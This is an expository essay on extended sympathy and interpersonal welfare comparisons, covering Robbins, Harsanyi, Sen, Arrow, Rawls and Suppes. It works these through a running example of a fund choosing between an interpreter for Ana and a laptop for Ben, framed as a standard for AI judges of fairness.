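# Extended sympathy and empathetic preferences as a standard for AI judges of fairness

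## What does it mean to compare being one person with being another?

Extended sympathy is a term from welfare economics for the judgement that it is better to be one person in one situation than another person in another. For example, someone might think it worse to be a tenant facing eviction than a landlord missing a month's rent. The economists John Harsanyi, Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Ken Binmore all used such judgements to work out what fairness requires, but they disagreed about how much the judgements can support. An AI system that has to decide between people can use the same judgements as a standard. Any judge of fairness, human or machine, has to consider the needs, tastes and circumstances that affect how people fare, and ignore who they are otherwise.

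Suppose a small fund can pay for either a sign-language interpreter for Ana, who is deaf (outcome X), or a laptop for Ben (outcome Y), but not both. On a welfare scale from 0 to 100 that means the same thing for both of them, they would fare as follows.

| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| X: interpreter for Ana | 90 | 30 |
| Y: laptop for Ben | 55 | 60 |

Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y. The Pareto principle, the least controversial rule in welfare economics, ranks one outcome above another when it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, but here each outcome is worse for somebody. A vote ends in a tie. The fund could toss a coin without comparing Ana and Ben, but it would then also toss a coin if Ben already owned a good laptop and wanted a lighter one. Some fairness verdicts rest on other grounds, such as a promise or a place in a queue. But anyone who decides for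 Ana or for Ben because one of them needs the money more, or would otherwise be left worse off, is making an interpersonal comparison, which is a statement that one person is better off than another or gains more.

### Robbins's objection

For much of the twentieth century, economists tried to do without such statements. Lionel Robbins (1932) made the most influential case against them while attacking a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, the more people have of something, the less they value another unit of it, so an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Moving money from rich to poor would therefore raise total satisfaction, as long as production did not suffer. Robbins accepted that we can rank the uses one person has for a good, but he thought it was a mistake to infer from such a ranking how much satisfaction two different people get.

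Robbins's reason was that nobody could test the result. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A or watch A choose. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Checking their bloodstreams would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins thought we could call this claim hateful but couldn't show that it was wrong.

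Robbins's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. He was willing to assume that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he firmly believed that modern societies run on any other assumption are unstable, but he objected to calling the assumption scientific. Someone who has to spend the fund's money must still compare Ana with Ben. Declining to do so leaves the higher-caste man's claim unanswered, and a judge of fairness has to be able to reject claims like his, which present a group label as a difference in how people fare.

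Many economists resisted at first. *Values in Economic Science* traces the reactions up to 1939, when the New Welfare Economics emerged and dropped interpersonal comparisons. Utility, which had meant satisfaction, now only recorded choice, so giving x a higher utility than y meant only that the person deciding prefers x. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* likens the change to behaviourism in psychology, which banned talk of minds and consciousness at around the same time. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) criticises the change, arguing that an unreflective positivism, the doctrine that only verifiable statements have meaning, did welfare economics great harm.

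Comparisons have since come back into ordinary use. Economists who study policy often use a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes using a utility number for each person. For most such rules to make sense, a higher number for Ana than for Ben has to mean that Ana is better off. Yet as Adler (2014) points out in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, a preference is a relation between one person and some outcomes, and it is not obvious how to get from there to a fact about two people. Welfare economists have not agreed on how to derive such comparisons from preferences.

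### Positions

Extended sympathy tries to answer this question with an extended ordering, which ranks positions instead of outcomes. A position, written (x, i), is being person i, with that person's tastes and traits, in outcome x. The statement "(x, i) is at least as good as (y, j)" means that person i in outcome x is at least as well off as person j in outcome y. Adler, who calls positions "histories", requires the ordering to be transitive (if one position is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third) but allows it to leave some pairs of positions unranked.

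Being Ana or Ben under X or Y gives four positions, and so six pairs to rank. Ana's own preference determines how (X, Ana) ranks against (Y, Ana), and Ben's determines how (Y, Ben) ranks against (X, Ben). The other four pairs compare being Ana with being Ben, and Robbins could find no test for these comparisons. The figures in the table imply a complete order, which from best to worst is (X, Ana), (Y, Ben), (Y, Ana), (X, Ben).

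The idea of comparing being one person with being another is much older than its formal notation. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith held that people can properly compare their own interests with those of others only by consulting an imagined impartial spectator, "this judge within". In a part Smith added in 1790, the spectator sees a man's present and future situations from nearly the same distance, but knows that they are very far from the same to the man himself. In the 1950s Harsanyi turned the spectator into an observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone. Arrow introduced the name "extended sympathy" in 1963, in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, a book that had based its theory of collective choice on individual rankings, with no comparisons between people.

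Arrow (2014), in *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social*, the Spanish translation of a 1978 paper, replies to the charge that such rankings are meaningless. Preferences concern hypothetical choices. A sick person prefers to be well even if no treatment exists, and if one were found, the preference could be tested by offering to sell it. So people can rank options that nobody can offer them. Arrow then puts everything that affects satisfaction on a single list of goods, including both wine and the capacity to enjoy it. Some of these goods cannot be transferred between people, but a ranking can include options that aren't feasible. Arrow supposes that everyone would rank the entries on the full list alike, and that people differ in what they get from an outcome, including their tastes.

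The step from "I would rather be well" to "I would rather be you" is larger than it looks in the example, as Arrow admitted. Most sick people remember being well, but someone who lacks an inner quality has never had the experience needed to judge what it adds. The judgement is therefore partly a guess, and two judges may guess differently, while the construction requires them to agree. Arrow also worried, though he found it hard to put into words, that treating a person as a list of qualities denies something about being an individual.

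### Whose tastes?

"Put yourself in her shoes" can mean imagining her circumstances with your own tastes and habits, or with hers. Suppose Ana is deaf and has signed since childhood, while Ben can hear and has never learned to sign. If Ben imagines being deaf but keeps his own tastes and habits, he would probably want captions, because he couldn't understand an interpreter. He may be right about that, but he would be wrong to assume the same of Ana, who wants an interpreter.

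Finding out what Ana wants corrects the mistake, but it does not rank her position against Ben's. Her preference for X puts (X, Ana) above (Y, Ana). To decide whether Ana without an interpreter is worse off than Ben without a laptop, somebody has to compare (Y, Ana) with (X, Ben), taking each person with the tastes they actually have.

In a passage that Adler reproduces, Harsanyi says that someone who imagines being in another person's position also takes on that person's "taste, his education, his social background, his cultural values" and psychological makeup. His example is a choice between eating meat with one's actual taste and eating fish with a quite different one. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, a review of recent models, connects this with Harsanyi's principle of acceptance. Under this principle, an observer who imagines being person i adopts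 i's own preferences and does not substitute a view of what would be good for i. The principle rules out Ben's captions, but it leaves open how an observer who has adopted first Ana's preferences and then Ben's should rank the two positions, since neither set of preferences was about being the other person.

### Empathy and sympathy

The name "extended sympathy" is slightly misleading, because the imaginative exercise it usually refers to is empathy. Empathy is taking up another person's point of view, whereas sympathy is caring about the person. Adler takes this distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who illustrates it with a child about to fall down a well. Someone who empathises feels, or imagines feeling, the child's fear, while someone who sympathises is concerned for the child's own sake. A sadist can have plenty of empathy without sympathy. Conversely, Gandjour cites Elliott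 Sober and David Sloan Wilson for the point that someone can be moved by another person's objective situation without any belief about what is going on in that person's mind.

Smith used the word "sympathy" for both care and empathy, at a time when English did not yet have the word "empathy". He begins his chapter "Of Sympathy" by describing care for others. Even selfish people, he observes, take an interest in the fortune of others, which makes the happiness of others "necessary" to them. A little later he describes something closer to empathy. Some people feel an itch in their own bodies when they see someone else's sores, because they imagine what they would suffer if they really were that person.

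A judge of fairness can go wrong by lacking either concern for people or an understanding of their lives. A judge who cares about Ana but doesn't know how she lives may buy her something she cannot use, while one who understands her life may feel no need to help her. Concern is also difficult to apply when two people have competing claims because, as Adler observes, nobody can be wholeheartedly concerned for one person alone and, at the same moment, for another person alone. In his account, a spectator therefore uses sympathy to rank two outcomes for the same person, but simply judges who is better off when comparing the positions of different people.

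### Levels, gains and gambles

The type of utility scale determines which comparisons the numbers in the table support. If utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters. If Ana's 90 is changed to 70, the four positions stay in the same order (70, 60, 55, 30), but her gain from the interpreter drops from 35 points to 15, while Ben's gain from the laptop is still 30. An ordinal scale that covers both people therefore supports comparisons of levels (Ben without the laptop is worse off than Ana without the interpreter) but not of gains. If each person has a separate ordinal scale, which is all the New Welfare Economics allowed, levels can't be compared between people either, because Ben's two figures could just as well be 1 and 2, or 1,000 and 2,000.

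Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the size of the intervals, as a temperature scale does. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the unit, but a rise that was twice as large as another is still twice as large. Comparing gains between people requires a unit of the same size for both, but a shared unit does not fix their levels. If we add 40 to both of Ben's figures, so that he has 70 in X and 100 in Y, the gains are still 35 for Ana and 30 for Ben, but Ben without the laptop is now above Ana without the interpreter, where before he was below her. A judge could therefore know who gains more without knowing who is worse off. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off depends on levels, while a rule that adds up everyone's welfare depends on gains.

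One well-known way to get cardinal numbers out of choices is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's choices among gambles maximise the expected value of those numbers. Give Ana's interpreter the number 1 and no support at all the number 0. Now offer her captions for certain, or a gamble that yields the interpreter with probability p and otherwise nothing. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, captions get the utility

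0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The endpoints 0 and 1 are a convention. If we used 20 and 50 instead, captions would score 41 and Ana's choices would be the same. We can run the same procedure on Ben, setting his laptop at 1 and no laptop at 0, but nothing in either person's choices makes Ana's 1 equal to Ben's 1, so each scale applies to only one person.

It is also disputable whether 0.7 measures how good captions are for Ana. Perhaps captions give her exactly half the benefit of an interpreter over no support, but she wants a better than even chance of the interpreter before she will gamble, because she dislikes risk. The number would then reflect both the benefit of captions and her attitude to risk. Adler regards the inference from gambles to welfare gains as much more contestable than Harsanyi realised, and Gandjour considers this one of the central objections to Harsanyi's model.

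To arrive at 90, 30, 55 and 60, an observer must know facts such as whether Ana would have captions in outcome Y or whether Ben could borrow a computer in outcome X, as well as what each of them wants to do with their days. The observer must then estimate how good each outcome is for the person who lives it, a step called projection, and put Ana and Ben on one scale with a common zero and unit. The estimate should take account of Ana's deafness, which changes what an interpreter does for her, but not her surname. The common scale is the hardest part because it cannot be derived from Ana's choices or Ben's. Harsanyi proposed deriving it from gambles whose prizes are the positions themselves.

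## How does Harsanyi get from imagined positions to a fairness verdict?

Harsanyi's method turns a moral question into a choice between gambles. An impartial observer chooses between X and Y while knowing everything about Ana and Ben except which of them the observer will be. The observer has an equal chance of becoming either, and Harsanyi considers the outcome that makes the better gamble to be morally better. He argued that a rational observer would rank outcomes by the average utility of the people in them. Economists call this result the impartial observer theorem.

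The argument relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of gambles, which was still new at the time. The encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* reports that commentators denied that the utilities in that theory had any significance for social welfare, and that Harsanyi wrote his first publication, while still a student in Sydney, to refute them. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) notes that the argument takes up only two pages of this 1953 paper and uses no symbols, and that the observer is ignorant of little more than his place in the distribution of income. In a 1955 footnote, Harsanyi added that the observer must also take on the tastes of whoever holds each place. A formal version followed in 1977.

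William Vickrey had published a similar argument in a single paragraph in 1945. Vickrey's observer is like an immigrant choosing a country without knowing what income he will have there, but keeping his own tastes wherever he goes. Mongin doubts that this is impartial enough for a moral judgement, because the observer never adopts anyone else's tastes. A hearing observer of this kind would repeat Ben's mistake about the captions.

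### From equal chances to an average

Under outcome X, the observer holds a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the position (X, Ana) and a 1/2 chance of (X, Ben). Under Y, the positions are (Y, Ana) and (Y, Ben), with the same chances. In a society of n people, each position has probability 1/n. Harsanyi assumes that X is morally better than Y exactly when the observer prefers the X gamble to the Y gamble. The equal chances make this preference impartial. The observer may care a great deal about whether someone who needs an interpreter will have one, but has no reason to favour Ana for being Ana.

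To compare the gambles, the observer follows expected-utility theory. Its most important axiom is independence. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer "tea if the coin lands heads, water if tails" to "coffee if heads, water if tails", because the water is the same in both. Given this and some more technical axioms, there is a number v(x, i) for every position such that the observer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. For outcome x, that expected number is

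(1/n) v(x, 1) + (1/n) v(x, 2) + … + (1/n) v(x, n).

Harsanyi gets the adding of utilities from expected-utility theory. Impartiality alone would not produce it, because someone could accept an equal chance of being each person and still reject the independence axiom.

The observer's choices among gambles also supply the common scale that neither Ana's choices nor Ben's could. We assign 1 to the best position, (X, Ana), and 0 to the worst, (X, Ben). The observer then chooses between being Ben with a laptop for certain and a gamble with probability p of being Ana with an interpreter and probability 1 − p of being Ben without a laptop. If the observer is indifferent when p is 0.5, then (Y, Ben) gets 0.5. If a similar question gives (Y, Ana) about 0.417, the four numbers are the welfare figures from the table, rescaled so that 30 becomes 0 and 90 becomes 1.

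Nothing so far connects the observer's preferences with those of Ana and Ben. The principle of acceptance makes the connection. It requires that

the observer ranks (x, i) at least as high as (y, i) exactly when person i ranks x at least as high as y,

and that the same holds for gambles between outcomes. In the earlier example, captions came 0.7 of the way from no support to an interpreter on Ana's own scale. When imagining being Ana, the observer must put captions at that same point, whatever the observer thinks of captions. All that the observer can still choose is where Ana's scale starts and how large its unit is. The observer's numbers for Ana's positions are therefore one version of Ana's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Writing u_i(x) for them, we get Harsanyi's formula:

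V(x) = (1/n) Σ u_i(x).

If we take the welfare figures for Ana and Ben to be their utilities as well, then

V(X) = (90 + 30) / 2 = 60,

V(Y) = (55 + 60) / 2 = 57.5.

The totals are 120 and 115, so the observer pays for Ana's interpreter.

Harsanyi excluded irrational and antisocial preferences from acceptance, as Gandjour notes. If Ben wanted Y partly because he would enjoy seeing Ana struggle, the observer would leave that enjoyment out. This exception brings back some of the outside judgement that acceptance was meant to remove, because somebody has to decide which preferences are antisocial.

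### The size of the unit

The verdict depends on the size of the unit on each person's scale, but not on where the scale starts. If we multiply Ben's figures by a, his gain from the laptop becomes 30a, while Ana's gain from the interpreter is still 35. Y wins if a is larger than 35/30, or about 1.17, so a judge who overestimates Ben's gain by a fifth, relative to Ana's, will give the money to the wrong person.

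Acceptance cannot prevent this mistake, because it only applies to comparisons between two positions of the same person. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, develops a criticism that the economist Prasanta Pattanaik made in 1968. Hammond shows that multiplying each person's utilities by a separate positive constant leaves everyone's own preferences unchanged, but that suitable constants can make any single person a dictator over a given finite set of social states. Robbins's visitor from another civilisation could adopt both equal chances and acceptance and still multiply the satisfactions of his own caste by ten.

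Hammond traces the problem to the fixed, equal chances. An observer who always has a 1/n chance of being each person never has to say how much a slightly greater chance of being Ana would be worth. Hammond therefore lets the observer also choose between gambles with unequal chances, as in the questions about p above. The answers fix both the levels and the units, but only for the observer who gives them, and the visitor would answer in favour of his caste. Mongin makes the related point that the formula is the same for every observer only if all observers already have the same extended preferences.

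Harsanyi thought evidence could settle the units. When two people have opposite preferences, he wrote in 1955, we look for the psychological differences between them and judge how these affect the satisfaction each gets from the two situations. In 1977 he wrote of conversion ratios that turn everyone's utilities into a common unit. Gandjour, following Weymark, objects that putting people on a uniform scale doesn't by itself show how strong their preferences are. For Ana and Ben, the conversion ratio would have to rest on facts a judge can at least look for, such as how much of a lecture Ana misses without an interpreter.

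Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains the aggregation theorem, an argument that uses no observer or imagined positions. As Karni and Weymark state it, if everybody's preferences and the social ranking obey expected-utility theory, and a Pareto condition connects them, then society ranks gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities. A coin toss between X and Y shows roughly why. Suppose the toss gives Ana an expected utility of 72.5 and Ben 45, and a third outcome gives them those same utilities for certain. Both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome, so by the Pareto condition society must be too. Society's value for the toss is halfway between its values for X and Y, so its value for the third outcome must also be halfway between them. A rule that always behaves like this has to be a weighted sum. The theorem leaves the weights open, so it can't determine whether to favor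 Ana or Ben until somebody has compared their utilities.

### Do the numbers measure welfare?

The calculation for Ana and Ben assumed that their welfare figures were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to equate welfare with these utilities. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls a doubt of this kind "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism.

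Suppose the table is right about welfare, but Ana and Ben both dislike risk, so that their choices among gambles fit the square roots of the figures. Either of them would then accept a welfare level of about 56 for certain in place of an even chance of 90 or 30, although the average of 90 and 30 is 60. Acceptance requires the observer to use the utilities that fit their choices:

X: √90 + √30 = 9.49 + 5.48 = 14.96,

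Y: √55 + √60 = 7.42 + 7.75 = 15.16.

The verdict reverses, and Ben gets the laptop. Nobody's welfare has changed, and neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about X and Y. Total welfare is still higher in X, so an observer who follows Harsanyi's argument exactly will here choose against the sum of welfare. If w_i is person i's welfare and g_i converts welfare into that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the argument establishes

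V(x) = (1/n) Σ g_i(w_i(x)).

The formula ranks outcomes by total welfare only if every g_i is a straight line with the same slope. A utilitarian who accepts the objection would remove g_i from the formula, but would then need a new reason for adding up people's welfare.

Harsanyi replied to Sen in 1977, in an exchange that Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. He argued that if social policy should maximise a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, then we are acting as utilitarians, and refusing to call those utilities welfare is just an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was, in a sense, right to miss it. The question of whether one cube is twice as big as another is indefinite until we say whether we mean side length, face area or volume. According to Greaves,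 talk of one welfare gain being twice as large as another was similarly indefinite before decision theory, and Harsanyi proposed a good way of making it definite. On this view, he did not confuse utility with a settled scale of welfare, because no such scale existed.

This defence answers the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject. It helps less in deciding between Ana and Ben, because the choice of scale determines who gets the money. Greaves would say that if the observer's choices between gambles fit the square roots, Y is better, and that we have no independent basis for the figures 90, 30, 55 and 60. But a judge may well have got those figures without using gambles, for instance by asking people to rate how their lives are going. That judge can add them up, but can't cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for doing so.

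Caradonna and Raines (2026) offer a newer defence in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They count people's utilities as comparable only if there is a common unit for measuring everyone's utility, as when one more unit of some good always adds 1 to everybody's utility. They prove that very few ways of adding up utilities pass this test when people follow expected-utility theory and have varied enough preferences. Those that pass are adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, as Harsanyi did; relative utilitarianism, which first rescales each person's utilities to run between the same two endpoints; the Nash rule, which in effect multiplies people's utilities together; and simple combinations of these.

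Square roots are not on the list, which helps Harsanyi against the objection as Sen and Weymark put it, but the list still does not settle the choice between X and Y. If the table's figures are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, X has the larger plain sum. Relative utilitarianism gives a tie when X and Y are the only options, because each person then has one outcome worth 1 and one worth 0. If we measure utilities from the table's zero, Y ranks higher under the Nash rule, because 55 × 60 = 3,300 is greater than 90 × 30 = 2,700. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units takes further economic or moral argument, and they do not claim that their utilities measure what people feel.

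### Whose attitude to risk?

The observer is taking a gamble, but Ana and Ben may also face gambles, and their attitudes to risk may differ from the observer's. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, built a more general theorem that allows for these differences. They take up Pattanaik's remark that when we treat the whole set-up as a single gamble, we "combine attitudes to risk of more than one person".

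We can adapt an example from Grant and colleagues to Ana and Ben. Suppose a sum of money can be divided between them, and the observer thinks that Ana with any given share is as well off as Ben with the same share. Ana considers a coin toss for the whole sum as good as half of it for certain. Ben is more cautious and considers the toss only as good as a third for certain. By acceptance, the observer must consider being Ana facing the toss as good as being Ana with half the money, and being Ben facing the toss as good as being Ben with a third. The observer also considers being Ana with half as good as being Ben with half, which is better than being Ben with a third. The observer should therefore prefer to face the toss as Ana.

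Harsanyi's formula does not allow this preference. Winning everything has the same utility whether one is Ana or Ben, and so does winning nothing, so the utility of the toss is halfway between the two for both of them. To keep the formula, the observer would have to withdraw the judgement that equal shares leave Ana and Ben equally well off, and say that half the money does more for Ben. That could be true if the first third of the money already covers most of what Ben needs. But Ben may simply hate gambling, in which case using the formula wrongly counts his dislike of risk as a greater benefit from half the money. The example raises the same question as Sen's objection, with the added difficulty that welfare converts to utility differently for different people.

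### Is a coin toss fairer?

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem in 1967, originally against the aggregation theorem. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same indivisible thing equally and would benefit from it equally. We could give it to Ana, or we could toss a coin. Either way, the observer, who is equally likely to be Ana or Ben, has a half chance of getting it. Harsanyi's formula therefore treats the two policies as equally good, but Diamond thought that a fair-minded person might prefer the toss because it gives Ben a chance.

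Harsanyi answered in 1975 that even if randomising promoted fairness, which he doubted, the coin toss would be superfluous. He argued that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given each child an equal chance of being each individual. It is hard to give Ben this answer, because the observer only imagines his chance of having been Ana, whereas the toss would give him a real chance.

Grant and colleagues make this distinction the centre of their theorem. They separate "accidents of birth", the imaginary lottery over who one will be, from "life chances", the real lotteries that people face once they are somebody. Harsanyi's observer applies the independence axiom to every mixture of the two. Grant and colleagues ask for less. Each person satisfies independence for real lotteries over outcomes, the observer satisfies it for the imaginary lottery over identities, and the observer accepts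 each person's preferences. They also leave aside lotteries that everybody agrees are worse than some alternative. With equal chances of being each person, the observer then values a lottery ℓ over outcomes by

V(ℓ) = (1/n) Σ φ_i(U_i(ℓ)),

where U_i(ℓ) is person i's expected utility from the lottery, and φ_i is an increasing function that converts it into the observer's own assessment.

Harsanyi's position and those of his critics imply different shapes for φ_i. If the observer is indifferent between life chances and accidents of birth, every φ_i is a straight line, and the result is Harsanyi's formula. If the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth, as Diamond would, every φ_i is concave, meaning it rises more slowly at higher levels, as a square root does. Pattanaik's concern requires allowing φ_i to differ between people. In the example of the divided money, the observer needs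 different functions for Ana and Ben.

Square roots can therefore enter the case of Ana and Ben in two ways, with different results for a coin toss between X and Y.

| | X | Y | Coin toss between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities equal the welfare figures | 120 | 115 | 117.5 |
| Utilities are square roots of the welfare figures | 14.96 | 15.16 | 15.06 |
| Utilities equal the welfare figures, and φ is a square root | 14.96 | 15.16 | 15.22 |

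In the second row, Ana and Ben dislike risk, so the toss is worth exactly the average of X and Y and is never the best option. In the third row, they are neutral about risk, but the observer cares about how their prospects compare. The toss gives Ana an expected utility of 72.5 and Ben 45. These are closer together than the 90 and 30 under X, and their total is higher than under Y, so the toss beats both outcomes.

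Defenders of Harsanyi can point out that the toss must end in X or Y. An observer who ranks Y above X will regret the result half the time, and could have avoided this by choosing Y. Diamond's view withstands this objection only if having had a real chance matters to the loser even after the coin has landed. Many people believe it does for something like a scarce hospital treatment. A judge who follows Harsanyi can never rank a lottery above the best of its possible results.

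An observer who cares about people's attitudes to risk does not always favour fair lotteries. Grant and colleagues describe a society in which everyone is extremely averse to risk but the observer hardly minds it. That observer might prefer people to know their fates by the time they are born, to spare them the discomfort of real uncertainty. The φ_i would then curve the other way.

### Why equal chances?

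Mongin finds two separate steps behind the 1/n in Harsanyi's formula. The first is that an impartial judge should reason like someone who doesn't know who he is. The second is that such a person should consider every possibility equally likely. This second step applies the principle of insufficient reason, associated with Laplace. One well-known difficulty with the principle is that its answer can depend on how we list the possibilities. If the judge lists only "deaf" and "hearing", it suggests a half chance of each, but if he lists every individual in the country, it suggests a much smaller chance of being deaf.

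Someone who keeps the first step but rejects the second can replace 1/n with the observer's own probabilities p_i, so that V(x) = Σ p_i u_i(x). For Ana and Ben, X still ranks first as long as the observer's probability of being Ana is above 30/65, or about 46 per cent. But this gives less weight to people the observer thinks he is less likely to be, which is odd for an impartial judge.

Harsanyi can defend equal chances more directly, as a way of giving everyone's interests equal weight. Mongin objects that this weakens the argument, which was supposed to derive equal treatment from ignorance. The objection matters if we want the theorem to prove utilitarianism from weak assumptions, but less for a judge of fairness, who must ignore names and group labels anyway and can adopt equal chances for that reason. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise treats the question as a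 moral one that decision theory cannot settle.

The other party to that dispute is the philosopher John Rawls, who rejected probabilities altogether. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they will be, but thought that they should judge each option by its worst position, a rule called maximin. Rawls measured positions by goods such as income and liberties and not by utility. If we apply the rule to utilities all the same, the average in Harsanyi's formula gives way to a minimum:

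V(x) = min u_i(x).

The worst position is 30 in X and 55 in Y, so the laptop goes to Ben.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose outcome Z puts both Ana and Ben at 31. Maximin ranks Z above X because the worst-off person has 31 instead of 30, even though Ana loses 59 points and Ben gains only one. An observer with an even chance of being either person would have to be extremely cautious to agree.

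Lara Buchak defends a position between these two, Weight-Ranked Utilitarianism, which keeps a version of the equal-chance assumption but gives more weight to worse positions. With two people, a weight of w on the worse-off and 1 − w on the better-off gives 90 − 60w for X and 60 − 5w for Y. Y wins once w is above about 0.55, so even a slight priority for the worse-off changes the verdict. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that Buchak's version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable, so giving up the plain average doesn't end the dispute about probabilities.

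## What did Arrow and Sen accept in extended sympathy, and what did they reject?

Harsanyi's average requires an observer to compare the size of Ana's gain with the size of Ben's. Arrow and Sen asked how much a judge can do with only a ranking of positions from best to worst, without knowing how far apart they are. For Ana and Ben, the ranking is (X, Ana), (Y, Ben), (Y, Ana), (X, Ben). Both economists accepted that such rankings offer a way out of Arrow's impossibility theorem. They were less confident that a judge could get the ranking right, and Arrow doubted that different judges would agree on it.

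### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a third student, Cara, also applies to the fund, and outcome Z is a travel grant for her. Ana ranks the outcomes X, Y, Z from best to worst, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cara ranks them Z, X, Y. Majority votes would then choose X over Y (Ana and Cara), Y over Z (Ana and Ben), and Z over X (Ben and Cara). The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

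Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he imposed:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
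- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become society's.

Arrow proved that with two or more people and at least three outcomes, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Such a procedure uses only each person's own ranking. Arrow limited it to rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to somebody else's. He was open that his result depended on this restriction. His statement of it, quoted by Dourado in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, begins "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility".

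With this exclusion, a judge in the case of Ana and Ben knows only that Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y. Suppose a rule ignores names, treats all outcomes alike and picks X. If we exchange the names, so that Ben prefers X and Ana prefers Y, the rule must still pick X because it ignores names. But the new case is also the old one with X and Y exchanged, so the rule must pick Y because it treats outcomes alike. To be consistent, the rule has to declare a tie.

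Ranking the positions removes the tie. If we number the four positions from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), X gives Ana 4 and Ben 1, while Y gives Ana 2 and Ben 3. Exchanging the names no longer turns one outcome into the other, because X contains the best and worst positions whoever holds them. The judge can therefore prefer X or Y without favouring anyone by name.

Arrow expresses the difference through the changes to the numbers that must leave the verdict alone. Let u(x, i) be the number for person i in outcome x. If comparisons between people mean nothing, then we can replace the numbers with

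u′(x, i) = g_i(u(x, i)),

where each g_i is any increasing function and can differ from person to person. If comparisons of positions do mean something, one function has to serve for everybody:

u′(x, i) = g(u(x, i)).

Arrow calls the second requirement co-ordinal invariance. We can still replace 90, 60, 55 and 30 with 4, 3, 2 and 1, but we can't raise Ben's figures while leaving Ana's unchanged.

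D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that, if we keep independence, measuring each person's utility more precisely doesn't help without comparisons between people. When a judge may look only at X and Y, there are two numbers for each person, and changing the zero and unit of that person's scale can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. To compare the sizes of one person's gains, the judge would need at least a third outcome, which the judge can't consider under independence.

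### Suppes's grading principle

Suppes (1966), in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, proposed a simple way to use a ranking of positions, in which each of two people ranks everything that could happen to either of them. For example, a man should think it better for a neighbour of equal economic status to get a thousand dollars than for himself to get fifty. By a person's ranking, one outcome is more just than another if it is at least as good for both people and better for one of them, either as things stand or after the two people swap places in one of the outcomes.

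We can apply the principle to welfare figures by sorting the numbers in each outcome from highest to lowest. Suppose outcome W leaves Ana at 25 and Ben at 85. Ben prefers W to X and Ana prefers X to W, so the Pareto principle cannot rank them. But X sorts to (90, 30) and W to (85, 25), so X is more just because it is higher in both positions. Ben's only complaint against X is that Ana holds the better position.

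The principle doesn't rank X against Y. From the better position to the worse, X is (90, 30) and Y is (60, 55). X is higher than Y in the better position but lower in the worse one, and swapping places doesn't change that.

Suppes knew that such cases were hard. In one of his examples, an arbitrator easily ranks four holidays from best to worst as Hawaii, Florida, New York and Chicago. One person can go to Hawaii or New York, and the other to Florida or Chicago. The arbitrator still finds it very difficult to compare Hawaii and Chicago with New York and Florida. As in the case of Ana and Ben, one outcome contains the best and worst positions and the other contains the two middle ones. In a different example, Suppes thought that a pair of middling results seemed fairer than a pair containing the best and the worst, although this judgment did not follow from his own principle.

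The principle also depends on people's initial rankings. Suppes conceded that it works only if those rankings already satisfy some criteria of justice, and he had no interesting criteria to suggest. If Robbins's visitor ranks every life in his own caste above every life in the lower one, the principle applies to that ranking as it would to any other.

Still, Harsanyi and a follower of maximin agree on a lot, because adding up welfare and giving priority to the worst-off never contradict sorting. They can disagree only where sorting fails to settle the matter.

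### From levels to leximin

Leximin ranks an outcome higher if its worst-off position is better. If the worst-off positions are equally good, it compares the next worst-off positions, and so on upwards. Arrow credits Sen with these tie-breaking steps. Without them, maximin ranks two outcomes as equal whenever their worst-off positions are equally good, even if everyone else is better off in one of them. The worst-off positions in Ana and Ben's case are not tied, so leximin ranks Y higher, as maximin does.

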